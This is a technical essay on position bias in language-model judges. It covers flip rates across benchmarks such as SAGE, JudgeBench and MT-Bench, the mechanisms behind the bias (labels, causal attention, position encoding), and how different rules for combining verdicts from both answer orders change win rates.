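A simple model shows why a judge's flip rate depends so much on which pairs it judges. Suppose the judge sees answer X as better than answer Y by q points and adds a fixed bonus of b points to whichever answer comes first. X's lead is then q + b when X comes first and q − b when Y comes first. X wins both times if q is greater than b, and Y wins both times if q is less than −b. If q is between −b and b, whichever answer comes first wins, so the flip rate is the share of pairs in this range.

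Suppose the judge's bonus for the first slot, b, is 1 point. If the score differences before the bonus are spread evenly from −10 to 10, a tenth of the pairs flip when the order is swapped. If the answers are closer together and the differences are spread evenly from −3 to 3, a third of the pairs flip with the same bonus.

Position bias tends to be stronger when two answers are closer in quality. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that swapping the answers changed the verdict less often as the gap between their scores widened. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in pairwise comparisons. Swap consistency was lowest when two models won about equally often and rose as one won more often than the other. But they estimated the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts, so part of this link comes from how they measured it.

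*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* avoids this problem by setting the difficulty before any judge saw the answers. Its benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the six answers come from six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to every question in both orders, giving 19,500 verdicts per version.

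The researchers checked that the answers in the hard pairs were closer in quality. A separate model trained to score answers gave the two answers in these pairs more similar scores, and human graders needed 10.4 minutes per comparison, compared with 7.3 for the other pairs. The table shows the share of pairs on which the verdicts from the two orders didn't match, counting a win followed by a tie as a mismatch.

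| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 15.7% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

All 13 judges were less consistent on the hard pairs, and for most of them the inconsistency rate roughly tripled. The writing style of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the hard answers, doesn't seem to be the reason. When a Qwen model wrote them instead, the rate for the one judge retested was 38.6%, compared with 38.8% before. The hard pairs resemble those in reinforcement learning, where the judge compares several attempts by one policy, so the higher rates are more relevant to training.

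These mismatches are not all position bias. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some would have changed their verdict if the same prompt had run twice, and close answers plausibly make that more common as well. There is a limit to what noise can do, however. If order has no effect, a judge has the same chances of saying X, Y or tie in both orders, and the two verdicts differ with probability

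1 − (p_X² + p_Y² + p_tie²).

Noise alone can make a judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree at most two thirds of the time on average, which happens when its three possible verdicts are equally likely. An average mismatch rate above 66.7% therefore requires a real effect of order. Some small models in SAGE exceeded this limit on the hard pairs, with Qwen2.5-7B at 81.5% and Mistral-7B at 76.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 25.0% is well below it, so these figures alone can't separate its position bias from noise.

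The researchers also had 20 graduate students judge a sample of 50 questions. The verdicts on the two orders of a pair differed 14.5% of the time on easy questions and 33.2% on hard ones. A different student judged each order, so these rates also include ordinary disagreements between people. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged both orders itself, so its better result doesn't necessarily mean it has less position bias than people.

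Position bias depends on the difference in quality that the judge can detect. JudgeBench pairs a right answer with a wrong one, so the difference is large, but a judge that can't solve the problem may miss it. Of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on both benchmarks, 13 flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%.

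The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell instead, from 3.8% to 2.2% and from 3.5% to 2.0% respectively. These two were also the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, agreeing with the known answer on about 96% of pairs. A judge that can find the error has a clear reason to prefer one answer, so position makes little difference. MT-Bench pairs often lack such a reason because the experts recorded preferences, not errors.

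The results by subject in SAGE fit this explanation. Among the hard pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 was inconsistent on 21.4% of those testing mathematics and 58.5% of those testing exact instruction-following. GPT-5-Chat had similar rates, 28.7% and 57.1%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is weak at mathematics, was inconsistent more often on mathematics (65.3%) than on instruction-following (49.6%).

The length of the text seems to matter much less than the difference between the answers. Shi and colleagues found only a very weak relationship between position bias and the length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt. When they compared their 15 judges pair by pair on MT-Bench, at least 12 judges agreed in more than half of the comparisons, and most judges failed to reach a consensus in fewer than 2%. The comparisons that split the judges also had the closest win rates and the most position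 bias.

### Stronger models and reasoning

More accurate judges usually flip less often on hard questions. Across the 17 judges in Norman and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between flip rate and chance-corrected agreement with the right answers on JudgeBench is about −0.89. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a judge that picks different winners in the two orders must be wrong in one of them. But the most accurate judges also do well on the pairs where they pick the same winner in both orders.

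The relationship is looser among OpenAI's main models. They improved steadily on JudgeBench from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, while their reported bias on MT-Bench rose from 0.045 to 0.053 to 0.083. Ties could partly explain that rise, but the flip rates also moved in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, the flip rate fell from 18.1% to 10.5% on JudgeBench, where answers are right or wrong, and rose from 7.8% to 11.4% on MT-Bench, which tests ordinary chat.

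Model size is no more reliable as a guide. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest reported bias of all 21 judges (0.002), while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the highest. But GPT-5.4-mini had a much lower reported bias than GPT-5.4 (0.013 against 0.083), although it flipped slightly more often. In SAGE, Qwen3-4B was more consistent than Qwen3-30B on both versions, and also more consistent than GPT-5-Chat.

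Reasoning might reduce position bias, because a judge that works through both answers has more to base its verdict on, but Norman and colleagues tested very little of it. They switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, did not turn it on for the Claude models, and limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens. They wanted to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict, and they warn that the results may not hold with reasoning on.

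The researchers expected three models designed to reason, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, to show a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but it was also the only one of the three that could reason during the test. The failed prediction is therefore poor evidence that reasoning doesn't reduce position bias, and one success with a small reasoning budget is not much evidence that it does.

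The paper's settings list no suppression for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7, but another passage counts MiniMax M2.7 among the suppressed models. GPT-oss 120B was among the steadier judges, with flip rates of 5.2% on MT-Bench and 11.5% on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 was among the least steady on MT-Bench.

SAGE tested the effect of reasoning more directly by running GPT-oss 120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The model became more consistent with more effort, but the paper calls the gain minor. SAGE also found that DeepSeek-R1-0528, which always reasons before it answers, was inconsistent on 39.6% of the hard pairs, compared with 46.7% for DeepSeek-V3-0324. The two models were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. In older tests by Shi and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini had the same swap consistency as GPT-4o on MT-Bench, 76%, and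 was four points more consistent on DevBench. Reasoning seems to have reduced inconsistency somewhat in these models without eliminating it.

Training a model specifically to judge had a larger effect in SAGE, though not always a good one. M-Prometheus-7B was inconsistent on 52.8% of the hard pairs, compared with 81.5% for the Qwen model it was built from. Skywork-Critic was inconsistent on 44.0%, compared with 57.3% for its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. But JudgeLRM-3B was inconsistent on 75.7%, compared with 68.7% for its base model, and the researchers suspect that it learned biases from its training data.

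Having a judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers lowered the mismatch rate by 16.1%, which suggests that judges' standards otherwise depend partly on which pair they are comparing. By contrast, a panel of three strong judges barely improved on its best member on the hard pairs (24.5% against 25.0%).

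## Why the order of answers changes the verdict

A language model's verdict could depend on the order of the answers for four reasons. The model processes text from left to right, so its reading of the second answer can depend on the first, but not the reverse. It also encodes the position of each token, which may give more weight to the answer nearer the verdict. It may favor the label "A" over the label "B" regardless of the answers. Finally, it may have learned from its training data that the better of two answers tends to come first, or last.

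Because an ordinary order swap changes slot and label together, researchers have to change one feature at a time to find the cause.

### Labels and slots

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the assistants' labels affected the verdict by renaming the assistants and repeating their test on pairs of nearly identical answers. They made the pairs by running GPT-3.5 twice on each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench. The rows below add up to slightly less than 100% where a judge broke the output format.

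| Judge | Names | Same winner in both orders | Favours first slot | Favours second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Usual | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | New | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Usual | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | New | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | Usual | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | New | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |

Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first slot was therefore mostly a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results barely changed, so the name can't explain its preference for the first slot.

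Under the new names, Claude-v1 favoured the second slot in 23 pairs and the first in 9. A fair coin would split 32 tosses at least that unevenly only about once in 50 tries, so the preference is probably real. Its cause is unclear. If each new name stayed with one slot, as the old names had, Claude-v1 may have preferred either the second slot or the name attached to it.

Two answers and two labels allow four arrangements, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out in *CalibraEval*.

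| First in the prompt | Second in the prompt | Change from the top row |
|---|---|---|
| A: answer X | B: answer Y | None |
| B: answer Y | A: answer X | Order only |
| B: answer X | A: answer Y | Labels only |
| A: answer Y | B: answer X | Order and labels |

CalibraEval corrects a judge's probabilities so that its preferences agree across arrangements. On RewardBench, ChatGPT's agreement with itself (Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 100) rose from 20.1 to 26.8 when the method required consistency after label swaps, to 27.4 when it required consistency after slot swaps, and to 32.0 when it required both.

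These gains are only weak evidence that labels and slots matter about equally. In the paper's equations, the "label swap" uses the arrangement in the last row of the table, which also changes the order. Li, Chen and colleagues write that researchers haven't agreed on which preference dominates.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of labels and order more cleanly in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. They used reinforcement learning to train judges on pairs in both orders, with one reward for correct verdicts and another for picking the same answer each time. They then changed the labels alone, the order alone, or both. The table shows how often the trained Llama-3.1-8B changed its choice of answer.

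| Test set | Labels only | Order only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.8% | 14.9% | 12.0% |
| JudgeBench | 21.0% | 54.5% | 41.7% |
| RewardBench | 12.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 37.2% | 33.1% | 12.8% |

Order mattered more than labels on three of the four test sets. On PreferenceBench, changing only the order or only the labels flipped about a third of the verdicts, while changing both flipped only an eighth. Two opposite preferences would produce this pattern. For example, if a judge adds 1 point to the first answer and subtracts 1 point from the answer labelled A, the effects cancel in the usual layout, where the first answer is also A. An ordinary swap changes both order and labels, so the effects still cancel. Changing only one of them shifts the difference between the answers' scores by 2 points.

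The training rewarded consistency only under the ordinary swap, so it did not discourage preferences that cancel in this way. They are harmless while the layout stays the same, but their effect could reappear if an evaluator changes it. The measurements also cover only the trained judge, and the original Llama's bias may be divided differently. Prompts that list B above A are also unusual, which could itself change some verdicts.

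Position bias can also appear in rubric scoring, where a judge reads one text and picks a score from a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* rearranges the list so that each score appears equally often in each position, which keeps a preference for a particular score from being mistaken for a preference for a position. Six judges still showed position bias, and its pattern varied from model to model.

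### Attention and position encoding

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a prompt in layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with information from other tokens. When the model updates token i, the weight of token j is proportional to

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ/√d) if j is not later than i, and zero otherwise.

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the model computes from the two tokens. The zero makes the attention causal, meaning that each token's representation depends only on that token and earlier ones. If X comes before Y, Y's representation depends on X, but not vice versa. Swapping the answers reverses this, so the model represents both differently even though their text is the same.

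Position encoding adjusts the query and key vectors according to each token's position. The most common kind, rotary position embedding, tends to reduce attention as distance grows, which should help the second answer because it is nearer the verdict. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest that causal attention generally favours more distant text instead. They also show that position encoding and causal attention are the only possible sources of an order effect in a transformer, because the remaining operations process each token separately, regardless of its position.

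Their method, PINE, makes the order invisible by changing both components:

1. The tokens of each answer may draw on the other answer, in both directions. Within an answer, attention still runs from left to right, because the model would otherwise lose the order of the words.
2. When the model updates a token in X, it treats X as the later answer, and when it updates a token in Y, it treats Y as the later one. For the tokens after both answers, including the verdict, PINE first computes attention without position encoding. The answer with the higher average then takes the nearer place.

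Neither step uses the original order. If a layer's inputs don't depend on which answer came first, its outputs don't either, and by induction neither does the verdict. This proves that every order effect in these models passes through attention, position encoding or both. The proof covers only the effects of order. A judge could still prefer the answer labeled "A", because the label is part of that answer's text.

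The proof does not show which slot a judge will favour. The researchers also tried a partial change relevant to this question, blocking attention between the two answers but keeping the position encoding. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs.

| Judge | Attention between answers | Right answer first | Right answer second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Normal | 80.3% | 66.0% |
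| Llama-3-8B | Blocked | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Normal | 62.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Blocked | 60.7% | 44.1% |

Blocking attention between the answers turned Llama's preference for the first slot into a preference for the second, as the theory of two opposing pulls predicts. In Qwen, it strengthened the preference for the first slot, which contradicts the theory.

Models of similar design differ in their position bias. On the full RewardBench, Qwen1.5-4B was right on 29.5% of pairs when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. For Qwen1.5-110B, the figures were 87.2% and 75.7%. *BayesJudge* estimates a bias parameter for each judge, which is zero when order has no effect and negative when the judge favors the second answer. On the same task, the parameter was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The transformer design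 makes order effects possible, but what a model learns in training must largely determine their size and direction.

Hiding the order of the answers from a judge does not necessarily make it much more accurate. On the reasoning pairs, the PINE paper reports gains of 0.8 to 11.7 points, depending on the judge, over the same judges on randomly ordered answers. Accuracy with random ordering should be roughly the average of the accuracies in the two fixed orders. For Llama-3-8B that average is 73.2%, but the reported baseline is 65.3%, a gap far too large to be chance. PINE scored 73.4%, so its real gain for this judge may be close to zero. For Llama-3-70B, using the average as the baseline reduces the gain from 8.7 points to about 3.5.

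A simpler way to hide the order is to block attention between the answers and give both the same positions. This cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the reasoning pairs to 56.5%, which suggests that a judge needs access to one answer while processing the other. PINE avoids that loss but takes about twice as long as an ordinary comparison, roughly as long as judging in both orders. It also requires access to a model's internal computations, so outside researchers can't apply it to closed judges such as Claude or GPT.

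Other methods also intervene inside the model. RoToR (2025) changes how a model handles positions, while UniBias (2024) switches off components that seem to carry bias, including attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention. In comparisons by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, UniBias raised Llama-3.1-8B's swap consistency on MT-Bench from 25.2% to 59.4%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's consistency on all four judging benchmarks. According to *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), almost all research on judge bias changes the input and measures the output without examining the model's internal activity.

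### Order regularities in training data

If the better answer usually came first in a model's training comparisons, the model could learn to use position as a clue. Zheng and colleagues suspected in 2023 that position bias might come from training data or from the model's left-to-right design, but they left the question to later work.

Training can change the bias. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its verdict without reasoning, training by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues raised its swap consistency on MT-Bench from 25.2% to 85.5%. The model kept the same causal attention and position encoding, so its earlier training must have caused much of the original inconsistency. This doesn't show that the earlier data had an order pattern.

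The bias could also arise without such a pattern in the training data. The researchers point out that standard reinforcement learning treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated tasks, so a model can earn a high reward in one order and fail in the other with no penalty for the contradiction. To test the training-data explanation directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same comparisons, with the better answer mostly first for one copy and mostly second for the other. Without such a result, the explanation is a conjecture, whereas experiments have directly shown effects of labels, attention and position encoding.

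### Instructions and written reasoning

The prompt can also change the bias, but telling a judge to avoid it is unreliable. When Li, Chen and colleagues told six judges to avoid position bias and not to favour particular labels, average agreement across arrangements fell for five of them. Qwen-14B's kappa dropped from 28.7 to 15.9. Examples worked better in 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues, where three sample judgments, one for each possible verdict, raised GPT-4's swap consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%.

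Asking the judge for an explanation before its verdict has mixed effects. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran judges with and without a short written explanation. They used the probabilities behind each verdict to calculate how strongly the judge preferred one answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then squared the gap between the scores from the two orders, which gives more weight to large gaps.

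| Judge and test set | Mean gap, with reasoning | Mean gap, without | Mean squared gap, with reasoning | Mean squared gap, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.312 | 0.355 | 0.174 | 0.172 |

For GPT-4o on RewardBench, reasoning left the mean gap unchanged but more than doubled the mean squared gap. Suppose swapping the answers shifts the preference by 0.4 on 20 pairs out of 100 and has no effect on the rest. The mean gap is then 0.08 and the mean squared gap is 0.032. If swapping instead reverses the preference completely on 8 pairs, both are 0.08. With reasoning, GPT-4o was close to the second case. The order affected few pairs, but it almost completely reversed the preference on those.

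The researchers attribute this to reasoning making the judge's verdict more confident. Once the judge has written an explanation that favours one answer, it gives that answer nearly all the probability. A slight initial preference caused by order could then become a confident verdict. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities was 0.002 with reasoning and 0.065 without.

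An evaluator who records only the winner would miss this sharpening, because a preference that moves from 0.45 to 0.55 already counts as a flip. Reasoning can still greatly reduce a weak judge's flip rate. In tests by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate from 74.8% to 31.8% on MT-Bench and from 65.2% to 51.5% on JudgeBench before they trained it. After training, the MT-Bench rate was already low, and reasoning reduced it only from 14.5% to 12.0%.

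The effect of reasoning on accuracy depended on the judge. When Wang, Zhang and Choi combined the probabilities from both answer orders, reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2% but lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 88.6%. They tried only one style of short explanation per task, so these results may not apply to judges that reason at length.

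## Judging in both orders and counting disagreements as ties

Any evaluator can choose which answer comes first in a judge's prompt, though few can change how the judge processes it. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described two ways to use that choice. In the conservative approach, the judge compares the answers in both orders, and an answer wins only if it wins both times. If the two orders produce different winners, the pair counts as a tie. In the approach they called more aggressive, the judge compares each pair once, in random order. They thought this could work with a large number of comparisons, but they used the conservative approach in their own experiments.

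Swapping the answers has since become the most common remedy for position bias, according to *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 comparison of nine ways to correct biased judges. But evaluators combine the two verdicts in different ways, and the choice of method can change a win rate more than the bias does.

### Four ways to combine two verdicts

Evaluators usually score a tie as half a win for each answer. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* to check whether reinforcement learning has improved a model. Their judges, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-nano, compare an answer from the trained model with one from the same model before reinforcement learning. In each order, the preferred answer earns one point. If the judge declares a tie, both answers earn half a point. The answer with more points over the two orders wins the pair. If the totals are equal,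 each answer gets half a win.

An evaluator can also average the judge's probabilities across both orders before choosing a winner, as Wang and colleagues do in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Suppose a judge gives answer X a 0.9 probability of being better when X comes first and 0.4 when X comes second. The two verdicts disagree, which counts as a tie, but averaging gives X a probability of 0.65, so X wins.

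A third option is to discard the flipped pairs. Zheng and colleagues did this for their best-known result, that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time on MT-Bench. That figure also excludes ties. When they kept all the votes and counted flipped pairs as ties, agreement was 66%. Random guessing would score 50% on the first measure and 33% on the second.

Finally, an evaluator can count a win only if it holds in both orders. *Judging the Judges* does this on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a worse one that looks appealing. LLMBar's labels include no ties, so a tie counts as an error, and a judge scores a point only if it picks the better answer in both orders.

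If the judge can declare a tie in a single order, evaluators also have to decide how to score X when it wins in one order and ties in the other. Under the tie rule as Zheng and colleagues state it, X gets half a win because it did not win twice. Averaging the two results gives X 0.75 of a win. Under the rule that Fu and colleagues use, X gets a full win because it leads by 1.5 points to 0.5. Two evaluators who both say they "judged in both orders and split ties" can therefore report different win rates from the same verdicts.

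### What each rule does to a win rate

A simple probability model shows how the rules differ. Suppose the answer in the first slot wins with probability σ(d + b), where d is that answer's quality advantage over the other and b is the judge's bonus for the first slot. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. Suppose also that the judge cannot declare a tie and that its two verdicts on a pair are independent.

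Let X be better than Y by d. When X comes first, it wins with probability

p = σ(d + b).

When X comes second, Y has the first slot and an advantage of −d, so Y wins with probability σ(−d + b). X wins with the remaining probability,

r = 1 − σ(−d + b) = σ(d − b).

X wins in both orders with probability pr, and Y wins in both with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). In all other cases the winner changes, which happens with probability p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. If X gets half a win for these ties, its expected score is

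pr + ½[p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r] = (p + r)/2.

Counting each tie as half a win therefore gives X the same score as averaging its win rates from the two orders. Assigning the slots at random gives the same score on average, because X's probability of winning is then equally likely to be p or r.

If the evaluator discards the flipped pairs, only double wins remain. The odds that X rather than Y has won twice are

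pr/[(1 − p)(1 − r)] = e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d).

The bias cancels, and X's win rate among the remaining pairs is σ(2d). The table shows the results when d is 1 and b is 0.8.

| Procedure | X's win rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased judge | σ(d) | 0.731 |
| One order, X always first | p | 0.858 |
| One order, X always second | r | 0.550 |
| One order, slots assigned at random | (p + r)/2 | 0.704 |
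| Both orders, half credit for ties | (p + r)/2 | 0.704 |
| Both orders, flipped pairs discarded | σ(2d) | 0.881 |
| Both orders, only double wins credited | pr | 0.472 |

The winner changes on 46.4% of comparisons. In 38.6% of them the first slot wins twice, and in 7.8% the second slot does.

Half credit makes the result independent of which answer came first, but it doesn't recover the win rate of an unbiased judge. The bias still pulls the score towards 0.5, from 0.731 to 0.704 in this example. With a bonus of 3 instead of 0.8, swapping the order would change the winner in 87% of comparisons, and X's score would fall to 0.551 even though the quality gap between X and Y is the same. A strong bias can therefore make two models look almost equal even when each pair is judged in both orders.

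Discarding the flips removes b from the result but exaggerates the difference between the answers. This happens even with an unbiased judge, which would give X 0.881 instead of 0.731. An answer must now win in both orders to count as the winner, and this requirement reduces the weaker answer's chance of winning by a larger factor than the stronger answer's.

The size of this exaggeration depends on the two verdicts being independent. At temperature zero, a judge may repeat a mistake in both orders, and the discarded pairs may be the ones with the closest answers. The formula σ(2d) then doesn't hold. The result for half credit doesn't require independence, because the average score over both orders is the average of the two win rates however the verdicts are related.

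Crediting only double wins gives X 0.472 and Y 0.064, which add up to much less than 1. Two equally good answers would each score 0.25 with an unbiased judge and less with a biased one, so these scores can't be read as ordinary win rates, where 50% means that neither side is ahead. A judge that always picks the first answer would give both answers 50% if disagreements earn half credit and zero if only double wins count. If disagreements are discarded, it would leave no pairs to score.

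Counting disagreements as ties instead of discarding them can change a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions against the same opponent. Model 1 wins 40 pairs in both orders and loses 20 in both, and the judge's verdict flips with the order on the other 40. Model 2 wins 15 and loses 5, with 80 flips. If each flip counts as half a win, Model 1 leads by 60% to 55%. If flips are discarded, Model 2 leads by 75% to 67%, but its score is based on only 20 pairs.

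Discarding contradictory verdicts can also make judges look alike. Zheng and colleagues compared three judges' verdicts with about 3,060 votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models. The middle column of the table counts contradictory verdicts as ties, and the last two include only cases where both the judge and the user named a winner.

| Judge | Agreement with users, all votes | Agreement, named winners only | Votes left |
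|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 |

GPT-4's agreement with users is 11 points higher than Claude's on all votes, but only 3 points higher on votes where both the judge and the user picked a winner. The users' own ties are the same for every judge, so more of Claude's votes were excluded because it declared more ties or contradicted itself more often when the order was swapped. An evaluator who discards pairs whose verdict changes with the order should therefore always report how many pairs are left.

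### Flipped pairs still contain information

Counting a disagreement as a tie records that the winner changed, but not how strongly the judge preferred each answer. Wang and colleagues measured how losing this information affects accuracy by combining the two orders at different stages. They had Llama-3.1-8B write a short explanation and then choose between a win, a loss and a tie. When they took a verdict from each order and combined the verdicts, accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7%, with ties counted as half right. When they averaged the probabilities from both orders and then took one verdict, accuracy rose to 73.1%. On MT-Bench, the same change raised accuracy from 57.5% to 78.1%.

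The stage doesn't change accuracy when both orders give the same verdict, so the entire gain came from pairs on which they differed. The logistic model suggests why. If X is better, (p + r)/2 is above 0.5 for any value of b, so the average probability favors X even when the two verdicts disagree. An evaluator who knows p and r can also recover the exact advantage, d, by averaging their log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)] and ln[r/(1 − r)]. In the example, these are 1.8 and 0.2, and their average is 1, the true value of d.

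Forcing the judge to pick a winner can still overstate its confidence. In the same RewardBench test, averaging the preferences from both orders before naming a winner raised the mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because a wrong winner adds more to this error than a tie does. Keeping the average preference as a number, without rounding it to a verdict, gave high accuracy and a lower error, between 0.207 and 0.222. This requires access to the judge's probabilities, which not every company provides. An evaluator who has only verdicts could run each order several times and use the share of wins instead, though the extra runs cost more.

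### Objections to the tie rule

The most obvious objection to the rule is that it doubles the number of calls. Assigning slots at random gives the same expected win rate with half as many calls, and it may also be more precise if new questions are easy to get. With 1,000 calls, an evaluator can judge 500 questions in both orders or 1,000 questions in a random order. The larger set gives a more precise win rate if X's chance of winning, averaged over both orders, has a standard deviation across questions greater than half the typical order effect, p − r. In the example this effect is 0.31, so the threshold is roughly 0.15. Real questions probably vary by more than that, because a model is usually much better at some tasks than at others.

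On a fixed benchmark there are no new questions to add, and judging each pair in a second order can only improve the estimate. Random assignment also leaves the verdict on each pair dependent on which answer was in which slot. This has little effect on an overall win rate, but it matters when the verdict is used as a label for a single pair or as a reward in training. In training, the choice of rule also changes what a policy can gain from.

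A better prompt may help more than a second order. *Judging the Judges* compared five judges with human votes on 400 MT-Bench pairs. The tie rule raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0% to 58.8%, while a prompt that required step-by-step analysis raised it to 65.2% with a single call. Combining the tie rule, step-by-step analysis and a scoring rubric raised it to 69.5%. With the better prompt, Claude's share of ties under the rule fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, so judging in both orders picked a winner more often. Llama 3.3 70B gained more from the swap (68.0%) than from step-by-step analysis (66.0%).

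The same study found that the tie rule can lower a judge's measured accuracy. The table gives agreement with human votes on MT-Bench and accuracy on LLMBar.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, tie rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
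| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The paper recommends against swapping on tests like LLMBar because the rule throws out correct verdicts on clear cases. But much of the loss comes from giving no credit when the two verdicts disagree. Suppose a judge never declares a tie and the better answer comes first in half of the pairs. If p and r are the judge's accuracies when the better answer comes first and second, its average accuracy in one order is (p + r)/2 and its score for double wins is pr. The difference is half the flip rate, so any flip lowers the score. By this arithmetic, GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points corresponds to a flip rate of about 22%. Half credit for each disagreement would have left its expected score unchanged.

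The gains on MT-Bench have a similar explanation. Human votes there include ties, so when a judge's two verdicts on a pair disagree and are counted as a tie, the result sometimes matches the human vote. None of these gains remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but the losses of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama on LLMBar were still significant.

Another objection is that a tie can mean either that the answers are equally good or that one is better but the judge's bias hides it. In the logistic model, an unbiased judge flips on 50% of comparisons between equal answers, and the biased judge in the example flips on 46.4% although X is clearly better. The tie rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases. *BayesJudge* raises this objection to any method that reduces conflicting verdicts to one label, since the label doesn't show whether the conflict came from the answers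 or the evaluator.

The direction of the flips helps to answer this objection. When two answers are equal, an unbiased judge's flips split evenly between the slots, but the flips in the example favour the first slot by almost five to one. An evaluator can also let the judge declare ties and report them separately from contradictions. A judge that calls two answers equal in both orders is consistent, so its verdict doesn't belong in the same category as picking each answer once.

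Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, object that the tie rule is a compromise because it takes twice as long and leaves the judge no more reliable. They propose training the bias out instead. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on up to 100,000 judgments by GPT-4, adding copies of the examples with the two answers and their GPT-4 scores swapped. Since the same answer then wins in either position, position doesn't help the model predict the winner.

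It is true that the tie rule changes only the final score and that the judge still makes the same errors. But many evaluators use a closed model that they can't retrain, and a fair score is often all they need. Training on swapped data also has limits. If GPT-4 chose the wrong answer because it came first, the swapped copy marks the same wrong answer as the winner in the second slot. The new judge learns no preference for either slot from this pair, but it still learns from a wrong label. Zhu and colleagues also compare verdicts before and after a swap to measure how reliable their trained judges are, so judging in both orders remains useful as a test even when it isn't used to correct the bias.

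The last objection is that ties reduce the number of decisive pairs, so a small difference between close models may disappear in the noise. In the example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a model that wins 55% of the decisive questions needs 617 of them to establish its lead. If a decisive result requires a win in both orders, an unbiased judge in the logistic model would need about 1,230 pairs to produce that many. A judge with a bonus of 0.8 would need about 1,440, and one with a bonus of 2 would need about 2,930.

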